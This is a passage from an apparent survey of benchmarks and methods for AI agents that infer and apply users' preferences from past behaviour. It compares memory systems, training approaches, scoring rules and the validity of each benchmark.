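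The memory system HIM-Agent groups similar past tasks and updates the groups daily. It compares the wording of the instructions and the sequences of taps, because two short instructions can look alike but lead to different actions. The agent then receives the most typical instruction and action sequence from the matching group.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL. Step success is the share of actions that match what the user did. The cumulative score gives more weight to early steps because a mistake there, such as opening the wrong app, ruins the steps that follow.

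| Instruction and memory | Step success | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 26.7% | 52.9 |
| Vague instruction, no history | 20.6% | 26.6 |
| Vague, with similar past records | 22.4% | 35.4 |
| Vague, with a model-written profile | 22.3% | 35.2 |
| Vague, with HIM-Agent | 24.0% | 42.3 |

HIM-Agent recovers more than half of the loss on both measures. The larger gain in the cumulative score suggests that it mainly helps the agent start correctly, for example by opening the user's usual app. Some of the gain may come from seeing how the user carried out a similar task, which helps with execution as well as inference.

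Most steps still fail to match, even when the instruction is complete. This is partly because the scoring penalises an agent that reaches the same result by a different route. The annotators kept only preferences with enough support in the records, so the results don't show how well the system handles ambiguous behaviour.

### Do strong models need a memory system?

If a model can read the whole history, a memory system may only remove useful information. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 invented users and more than 2,000 preferences, some of which change over time. The agents order deliveries, choose local services and book travel by calling functions, without a browser. The users' histories mix conversations and records of behaviour with irrelevant material.

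Each model worked in three ways. It read the full history, relied on notes that it had written and updated itself, or received past records that an embedding model had retrieved. The table shows average success over four attempts for a selection of models:

| Model | Full history | Own notes | Retrieved records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
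| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

The strongest models did best with the full history, while several weaker ones did better with a memory. Chen and colleagues write that most models get worse when they rely on memory. Their results support this for retrieved records, but notes helped about as many models as they harmed. Weaker models probably have more trouble finding the relevant parts of a long input, so a shorter one helps them more than the omissions hurt.

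This does not contradict the PersonaTrail results, where even agents given the raw history performed well below those using PacMem. A browser log is largely clicks on menus and buttons, so condensing it removes a lot of clutter. VitaBench's conversations and order records are easier to read without condensing. Successors to the newest of these models have also come out since May 2026, and a model that reads long inputs better should need a memory system less.

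Longer reasoning made little difference. Chen and colleagues ran seven models with and without an extended reasoning mode. With the full history, five models gained 1.6 to 5.7 points from extended reasoning, while GLM-5.1 lost 2.6 and Kimi K2.6 lost 8.5.

Giving agents the user's true preferences helped less than it had on AdaptArena. The DeepSeek and Claude models reached only 52.7 and 51.2 per cent, and most other model families stayed below 50. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated option instead of one that suited the user. Some tasks also depend on circumstances the agent must find out, so a correct list of preferences is not always enough to identify the right action.

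The models were also inconsistent. With the full history, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 66.4 per cent of tasks in at least one of four attempts, but only 33.7 per cent in all four. So in about a third of the tasks, the model had enough information and skill to succeed but did not do so reliably. Training might fix this, but it is not obvious that a better memory would.

### Training on shopping records

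In October 2024, Cai and colleagues made the first attempt to train a personalised agent of this kind. Their benchmark, PersonalWAB, uses the purchases and reviews of 1,000 real Amazon customers. A language model wrote the requests for the agent to search for a product, recommend one or write a review. The agent chooses a function, such as product search, and supplies the input.

Their method, PUMA, first retrieves past purchases similar to the request and keeps only the details the function needs. The researchers then train Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate suitable function inputs that the researchers constructed with simple rules or ChatGPT. In the second, direct preference optimisation, the model produces several inputs for each request, and training makes the best-scoring one more likely and the worst less likely. "Preference" here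 refers to favouring one output over another, not to the user's tastes.

Search and recommendation scores depend on where the right product appears in a list of ten, from 1 for first place to 0 if it is missing. Review scores measure similarity to the customer's actual review.

| Method | Search | Recommendation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no memory | 0.647 | 0.000 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4o with PUMA's memory | 0.649 | 0.048 | 0.449 |
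| Llama 2 7B with full PUMA | 0.652 | 0.054 | 0.538 |
| Full PUMA without memory | 0.643 | 0.008 | 0.496 |

Training let a small model match or beat a much larger one, most clearly at imitating a customer's reviews, but it did not produce good recommendations. PUMA chose the right function for 98.7 per cent of recommendation requests, but its score of 0.054 means the right product seldom appeared in the list of recommendations. Part of the problem may be the separate recommender, which produces the list from the past purchases that the agent passes to it. Without a memory, the agent has no purchases to pass, which explains much of the drop in the score to 0.008.

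In search, the history made almost no difference. The model that wrote the requests was given the target product's brand, category and features, so a request could contain most of what the agent needed.

Yang and colleagues object that PersonalWAB covers a single domain, replaces the browser with function calls and uses purchase records instead of browsing logs. Cai and colleagues had defended the function calls by arguing that graphical interfaces exist for people and agents do not need them. Their argument is reasonable for a shop that offers such functions. On any other site, the agent has to use the graphical interface and can lose a preference when a filter resets, a failure that PersonalWAB cannot detect.

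### Reinforcement learning with Orion

*Orion* (Hu, Ge and colleagues, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) rebuilds PersonalWAB with vaguer requests and a simulated user who answers questions. It criticises PUMA for averaging a user's behaviour into one fixed profile. This criticism does not fit PUMA well, because PUMA retrieves individual purchases, but it does apply to any system that summarises a user once. For example, someone who buys cheap household goods may still want an expensive camera, and a "price-conscious" profile would mislead the agent.

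Orion groups purchases by category and writes a small profile of likes and dislikes for each group. For a new request, the agent receives the likes from the closest group and the user's general dislikes. It revises this profile after each exchange and can ask the user to clarify.

Training starts with 400 simulated conversations, which teach Qwen2.5-7B to reason before it acts. The model then practises with the simulated user. It earns a point for reaching the user's goal, and GPT-4o-mini rates each action from −1 to 1 for how well it fits the profile. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others in its group and reinforces the better ones.

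| Method | Search | Recommendation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with PUMA-style prompts | 42.8% | 2.6% | 30.5% |
| Orion after imitation only | 55.5% | 8.2% | 40.5% |
| Orion with PPO, an older reinforcement method | 58.5% | 10.3% | 45.5% |
| Orion with GRPO | 62.5% | 19.8% | 50.5% |

Hu and colleagues report gains of 17 to 20 points over the strongest existing methods, but those methods use prompts without training, and the comparison does not include PUMA's trained model. Reinforcement learning added 7 to 12 points over Orion trained only by imitation, which is a closer comparison.

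Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time. Replacing the category profiles with a single profile lowered the average score the most, from 44.3 to 30.8 per cent. Preventing the agent from asking questions lowered it to 32.1 per cent, and leaving out reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, lowered it to 34.7 per cent. Memory and questions thus mattered at least as much as reinforcement learning.

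These gains do not all come from better inference. The simulated user knows the correct answer and reveals information when the agent asks, so some of what the agent learns was never in the history. The step-by-step reward measures whether an action fits the profile, not whether the profile is right. It trains the agent to apply preferences that have already been put into words, the step where many PacMem runs failed.

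### What each remedy leaves unsolved

The remedies work on different steps, so their gains might add up:

| Remedy | Clearest improvement | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank | Operating websites | Losing the user's particular choices |
| PacMem | Retrieving past pages and preferences | Applying them, especially across several sites |
| HIM-Agent | Choosing the right app at the start | Matching the later steps |
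| Longer reasoning | No consistent gain | Inferring and applying preferences |
| PUMA | Choosing the function and imitating reviews | Finding a product the user would choose |
| Orion | Applying a profile and asking questions | Untested on web pages |

PacMem's agents had no special training, and the agents trained with PUMA and Orion never had to set a filter or recover from a failed click. A useful next experiment would be to train an agent on replica websites with PacMem's entries in its input, and reward it only if the final page matches the user's true preference. Comparing it with an untrained agent that receives the same entries would show whether this training can prevent the failures that occur even when the preference is already in the model's input.

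## Do these benchmarks test personalisation or instruction-following?

Kim and colleagues built Persona2Web on the view that an agent that reads a preference and applies it is only following instructions. If they are right, tests that supply a written profile don't measure personalisation. Their argument holds for preferences written into the request but not for profiles, because an agent given a profile still has to pick out the preference that matters. Most of Persona2Web's own requests also reveal part of the answer by naming the kind of preference to look up.

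### The argument in steps

Explicit statements reduce personalisation to instruction-following, Kim and colleagues write, because agents then "simply apply given information" and do not infer what the user wants. In full, the reasoning runs:

1. An agent personalises when it infers what this user wants.
2. If the preference is stated, the agent can succeed by applying it, without inferring anything.
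3. Success with a stated preference therefore does not show that the agent can personalise.
4. A test of personalisation must therefore leave the preference implicit.

When the request says "a female doctor", the agent is following an instruction rather than personalising, because it would tick the same box for anyone who typed those words. A profile is different because it lists many preferences without indicating which are relevant to the current task.

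The first step also defines personalisation too narrowly. If personalising means filling in missing details as the user would have, an agent that finds the right line in a profile and applies it has personalised. Two users with different profiles would get different doctors from the same request.

Kim and colleagues do not keep to the narrow definition themselves. They report that "clear queries still lead to personalization failures", meaning that agents did not apply what they had been told even when the request stated everything. Under the narrow definition, those would be failures to follow instructions.

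A more practical reason to test agents on histories is that agents will often have nothing else to work with. Yang and colleagues point out in PersonaTrail that users are generally unwilling to describe their own tastes, and that such descriptions soon go out of date. This reason applies whether we call the use of a profile personalisation or instruction-following.

### Choosing among stated preferences

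An instruction is given with the task it applies to, but the agent has to work out when a preference applies. A preference for vegan food matters when the agent orders groceries but not when it buys a phone case, and it may not apply to a dinner for guests.

In AdaptArena, all six backbone models that Shin and colleagues tested did worse with the user's full profile than with only the preferences a task needed, by 15 to 21 percentage points. Qwen-3-VL-32B-Thinking's success rate fell from 40.83 to 25.21 per cent, a loss of nearly two fifths of its successes. Neither condition requires any inference from behaviour, and a list of twelve items takes almost no searching, so most of the loss must come from choosing badly among known preferences.

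Chat models have similar trouble within a single conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a set of 3,000 preferences, each paired with a question whose answer should take the preference into account. The user states the preference, the conversation moves to other subjects, and the user then asks the question without repeating the preference. Without a reminder, most of the ten models followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. That much text fits easily into a model's input, so the preference was still available to the models, but they failed to connect it with the question.

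PrefEval also has two conditions labelled implicit, but in both the user still puts the preference into words. According to *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), in one the user picks from four options the assistant offers and gives a preference, and in the other the user reveals the preference while discussing something else. The paper adds harder forms, including metaphors, rhetorical questions and preferences that develop through experiences over several sessions. These are closer to implicit preferences, although a remark in a conversation is still easier to interpret than a click.

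The difficulty persists in newer models, although they handle long inputs much better than the old models tested in PrefEval. In VitaBench 2.0, described earlier, DeepSeek and Claude models from 2026 completed only about half of the tasks even when given the user's true preferences, though some of those failures had other causes.

### A shopping test that supplies the profile

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written profile and has them find products on the open web. It treats using that profile as personalisation, but by the argument in *Persona2Web*, this would count as instruction-following. Dongha Lee of Yonsei University is the corresponding author of both papers.

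The profiles come from real Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews. For each customer, the researchers kept only purchases from the product type that person bought most often. They used GPT-5-mini to turn these purchases and reviews into a short description of the person's tastes and constraints, which the agent receives along with any request. Some requests give an exact product title, and others give only a product type, such as earbud headphones. In some tasks there is no request, and the agent has to suggest things the person might like.

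GPT-5-mini also wrote a checklist of about 20 criteria for each user, covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance and delivery. It then judged whether each recommended product met each criterion. The score is the average share of criteria met.

Across 350 tasks, the best of eight systems met 38 per cent of the criteria when the request gave an exact title, and 21 per cent when there was no request. Much of the shortfall came from bad links rather than misjudged taste. Depending on the system, 25 to 59 per cent of recommendations led to a page that did not exist or did not show a product. When the researchers counted only cases where every link worked, scores for exact-title requests rose to between 39 and 54 per cent.

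Even those scores are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how high a good shopper would score. A customer who asks for a particular coffee wants that coffee, even if it breaks some of the rules that GPT-5-mini derived from other purchases. The requests were based on products the customers had bought, so the researchers could run the checklist on those products. If those products met only 60 per cent of the criteria, a score of 54 would be very good.

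Some errors look like failures to choose among stated preferences. Systems that combine a language model with a search engine often searched by brand when the profile emphasised function. Some web agents recognised that a product was over budget or could not be delivered to the user, but stopped without trying another shop.

Kim, Heo and colleagues also checked the profiles against real ratings. GPT-5-mini had to pick which of two products a customer had rated higher:

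| What the model received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The request | 54% |
| The purchase history | 70% |
| The written profile | 78% |
| The checklist | 81% |

On this test, a written profile helped the model more than the record it summarised. However, both products came from the customer's own history, and the paper does not mention withholding the reviews of those products from GPT-5-mini when it wrote the profile. The profile may therefore have contained the answer.

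AgenticShop supports the objection to Kim and colleagues' argument, since agents evidently still get a lot wrong even with a written profile. It is a weaker measure of how well agents serve real people, because GPT-5-mini generated the profile and the checklist and also did the judging. An agent therefore scores well when its choices match GPT-5-mini's account of what the customer likes.

Disagreements like the one over what counts as personalisation are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the extent to which a score measures what it is named after. It recommends defining the phenomenon first and then measuring only that. "Personalisation" currently covers at least four abilities: noticing that a preference matters, finding out what it is, choosing among several, and applying the right one. A benchmark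 can test one of these well and barely test the others.

### Requests that name what to look up

Persona2Web's version of the doctor task asks for doctors who "match my preferred provider gender at my preferred website". The agent does not know which gender, but it knows that gender matters. Requests in the other benchmarks give away more or less than this:

| Benchmark | Request | What it gives away |
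|---|---|---|
| Persona2Web | A doctor of "my preferred provider gender" | Gender matters |
| PersonaTrail | A book in "the genre I usually enjoy" | Genre matters |
| AdaptArena | A waterproof case "for my phone" | The phone model matters |
| AdaptArena | The travel time from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building | Nothing |
| APeB | "campus ootd" (outfit of the day) | Nothing about the shopper's taste |

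The clue words are a by-product of how researchers write the requests. Kim and colleagues start from a complete request and replace "female" with the name of its category. In PersonaTrail, a template has a slot labelled "Genre", and a language model turns the label into a natural phrase.

Noticing that a preference matters is a separate skill from looking it up. A user who types "Find me a doctor for a check-up next week and book it" leaves both to the agent. If the request also contains clue words that indicate which categories of preference matter, the agent only has to look up the values. Kim and colleagues write that their agents must work "without explicit cues", but their requests do contain cues to the categories, though not to the values.

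The scoring makes the clue more valuable, because an agent can earn the retrieval points for a preference only by querying the history about that category, which it can copy from the request.

Some Persona2Web requests tell the agent less about the preference. In the shore-excursion run, for example, the request mentioned only "my usual preferences and budget", and the agent's vague first query echoed it. Kim and colleagues could sort their 150 level 2 requests by how precisely each one names the preference and compare the success rates, without any new runs.

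Persona2Web also tests, to a small extent, whether agents notice relevant details that the request leaves out. On sites such as Amazon and the restaurant-booking site Resy, the user's location makes up a third of the preference score, even if the request never mentions it. A separate location score would show how often agents think of it unprompted, but Kim and colleagues publish only the combined score.

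In AdaptArena, agents did better on the types of preference whose sample requests contain a clue. They matched the user's phone model ("my phone") and location ("from here") about twice as often as the means of transport, which the route request doesn't mention. Retrieval almost never failed for any of the three. The gap fits the idea that clue words help, but phone models and locations are also easier to read off a screenshot.

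AdaptArena cannot measure whether the backbone model notices that information is missing, because its software looks up a preference before every task. Persona2Web's on-demand agents have to decide when to consult the history, but the request usually tells them what to look for. So neither benchmark requires an agent to work out both when to look and what to look for. iPrefBench comes closer, since Jordan's usual seat at the bar was relevant to a request that did not mention seating, but it tests phone apps, not websites.

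Persona2Web could add a fourth version of each request after level 2. This level 3 request might read "Find me a doctor in my area". The drop in success from level 2 to level 3 would be an estimate of how often agents fail to notice that a preference matters.

### Does the user want the preference applied?

When a request contains no clues, it is less clear what the user means. One AdaptArena user asks for the manufacturer of the first video game product "in the list". According to the answer key, the agent should first narrow the list to Xbox One games and sort it by name, because that is how this user browses. But the user may well mean the list as the shop displays it. Similarly, a person who usually drives may want to know how long a journey takes on foot.

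Shin and colleagues reviewed every task to make sure that it was ambiguous without the history and had one answer once the preference was known. This makes the tasks solvable, but a user might still not expect the preference to apply. Clue words such as "my preferred provider gender" are useful because they make it clear that the user wants the preference followed.

Wording can also help an agent less visibly, by letting a similarity search link the evidence directly to the preference. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) reports that the two are usually close enough in meaning for this in earlier tests of implicit preferences, including PrefEval. VIBE-Bench covers chat models, but the web benchmarks have much the same feature. PersonaTrail's users show their taste in films on the site where the agent later has to find one, and AdaptArena's users reveal how they travel while looking up a route.

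Human assistants often use what they know about someone in one area to make choices in another. If someone's grocery orders never include meat, an assistant might look for a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. Persona2Web has at least one task like this, where an agent worked out a user's work-related book category from searches for online courses. Some iPrefBench tasks also require this, using evidence from another app. Otherwise, these benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can find evidence on the same subject as the request.

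### Histories written from the answer

In most of these benchmarks, the researchers chose the preference first and had a model produce behaviour to match. The tested agent then has to recover that preference from the behaviour.

AdaptArena is the clearest case, because each session is a recording of an agent following an instruction that stated the preference, and the tested agent has to reconstruct that instruction.

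Designing histories to display a preference is a reasonable way for researchers to know the right answer. An agent that cannot recover a preference from such a history is unlikely to do better with behaviour that has many other causes. High scores would be less informative than failures, because the designed histories leave out much of what makes inference hard.

The main gap is that generated histories contain few patterns with causes other than preference, such as which doctors were available. The generator repeats a choice mainly because the user's profile calls for it. An agent that treats every pattern as a preference would therefore do well on these tests but annoy a real user.

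AdaptArena accidentally shows GPT-5 mistaking task requirements for users' habits. Shin and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise each user from the recorded thoughts and actions of the agent that had produced the sessions. All three summaries they publish describe someone who likes to check SKUs, the codes that shops use to identify products. None of these users has that preference. The agent looked up SKUs because some tasks required it.

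The summaries also covered only about half of the true preferences (51.67 per cent), even though GPT-5 had access to the reasoning of an agent that had been given each one. Agents using these summaries succeeded in 14 to 18 per cent of tasks. A written profile is only as good as the inferences behind it, so giving one to an agent can shift the difficult step of inferring preferences to whatever writes the profile.

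The benchmarks also lack cases where the right conclusion is that the user has no preference. PersonaTrail contains only solvable tasks, and iPrefBench's reviewers rewrote the history wherever the evidence was weak. The benchmarks therefore don't reward an agent for recognising that the evidence is too weak to act on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and say they could relax it by changing a preference halfway through a history, giving a user two preferences of the same kind, or keeping requests whose target no longer exists. These changes would not add patterns that arise from availability or chance, but benchmark designers could plant those in the same way.

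A model might also find it easier to interpret behaviour that it or a related model produced. Qwen3.6-27B generated PersonaTrail's histories and was one of the models tested on them. Given the relevant raw sessions, it succeeded in single-website tasks more often than Gemini 3 Flash. Familiarity could explain part of this difference, though the two models differ in many other ways. Shin and colleagues considered the same risk for Qwen-3-VL-32B-Thinking, which recorded AdaptArena's sessions. They were somewhat reassured because it had the lowest success rate of the six backbone models. But the backbone models never receive the history, which GPT-5-nano reads for them, so a low score is not evidence against such an advantage.

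Real records avoid all of this, but their answer key is uncertain because nobody knows why the shoppers in APeB bought what they did. Their histories do contain usable evidence. When models had to identify the purchased product among similar ones, Yang, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 67 per cent with the search alone to 81 per cent with preferences extracted from the history. This shows that past behaviour predicts a purchase, which is not quite the same as knowing what the shopper wanted.

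### Which controls each benchmark ran

The table covers five controls, which are extra runs that test whether agents could have got their score without inferring the preference. "Human readers" are people who tried to recover the preference or predict the choice from the same record, without knowing the answer.

| Benchmark | No history | Another user's history | Counting rule | Closely matched options | Human readers |
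|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona2Web | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AdaptArena | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PersonaTrail | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| APeB | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| iPrefBench | One model | No | No | No | Partly |
| AgenticShop | No | No | No | No | No |

Testing an agent without the user's history shows how far it gets with guesses and common sense. The result is useful only if a correct guess can count as a success, which is uncertain for Persona2Web. The equivalent test for AgenticShop would withhold the user's profile. Without that test, we can't tell how many of the criteria any decent product would have met.

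Giving the agent another user's history tests whether a history helps only in general ways unconnected with the user. Persona2Web and PersonaTrail could add this control easily because they already have many users. iPrefBench has only one user, Jordan, so its researchers would first have to invent another.

Researchers can use a counting rule to test whether the task needs a language model's judgement, but if the rule fails, they have ruled out only that particular rule.

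When the options are closely matched, a model can't succeed just by picking the type of product requested. Close matching matters most when a model chooses from a list, as in APeB. On a website, the agent chooses from whatever the site offers, and the task is much easier when a shop has one suitable product than when it has twenty.

Asking people to infer preferences from the same record tests whether it contains enough evidence. If careful readers can't recover a preference, we learn little about an agent from its failure to do so. This control matters most for Persona2Web, because its evidence is scattered over 2,000 entries and no one has measured how much of it a person could find. iPrefBench's reviewers checked the evidence, but they also decided the correct answers, so their agreement is weaker support for the evidence being sufficient than a blind reading would be.

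APeB has the most complete set of controls but does not require the agent to operate a website. Among the benchmarks that do, AdaptArena has the most controls. None of the five controls accounts for clue words such as "the genre I usually enjoy", because an agent given the wrong history or no history still reads them in the request.

### What the judges give credit for

Language models decide the main scores in Persona2Web, PersonaTrail, iPrefBench and AgenticShop, but not in AdaptArena or APeB.

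Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Three of PersonaTrail's authors labelled 100 verdicts on each measure. They agreed with the judge 97 per cent of the time on whether the agent had returned to the right past page and 95 per cent on whether it had completed the generic task, but only 88 per cent on whether it had applied the preference. In AgenticShop, agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.73 between the judge and people and 0.77 between two people.

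The judge's error rate of 12 per cent matters most when the true rate is low. Qwen3.6-27B applied the right preference in 8.9 per cent of single-website tasks without a history and in 64.1 per cent with PacMem. If the judge were wrong in 12 per cent of both its positive and its negative verdicts, the corrected figures would be about 19 and 61 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 55 points to 42. Memory would still help, but the score without a history would double. The judge's errors probably have a smaller effect than this, because an agent that knows nothing about the user gives the judge little to misread.

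The scoring rules raise a more serious doubt than the judge's mistakes. PersonaTrail gives credit for a preference that appears only in the agent's reasoning, and its check on the generic task ignores preferences. Under the rules as written, an agent could be counted as successful if it noted that the user likes mysteries and opened the user's usual film site, but finished on the page of a comedy. Yang and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but they could find out by rescoring the successful runs on the final page alone.

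Persona2Web raises the same doubt by giving agents credit for trying to apply a preference, even if they fail. Such rules are useful for diagnosis because they separate an agent that never found the preference from one that found it but couldn't work the filter. They are less suitable for a success rate, since a failed attempt doesn't help a user who wanted a mystery and got a comedy.

The researchers who built PersonaTrail and AdaptArena also validated the benchmarks' model judges. The agreement between researchers and judges shows that a model can apply the researchers' criteria consistently. The user whose preferences are at stake might apply different criteria, and the users in both benchmarks are invented.
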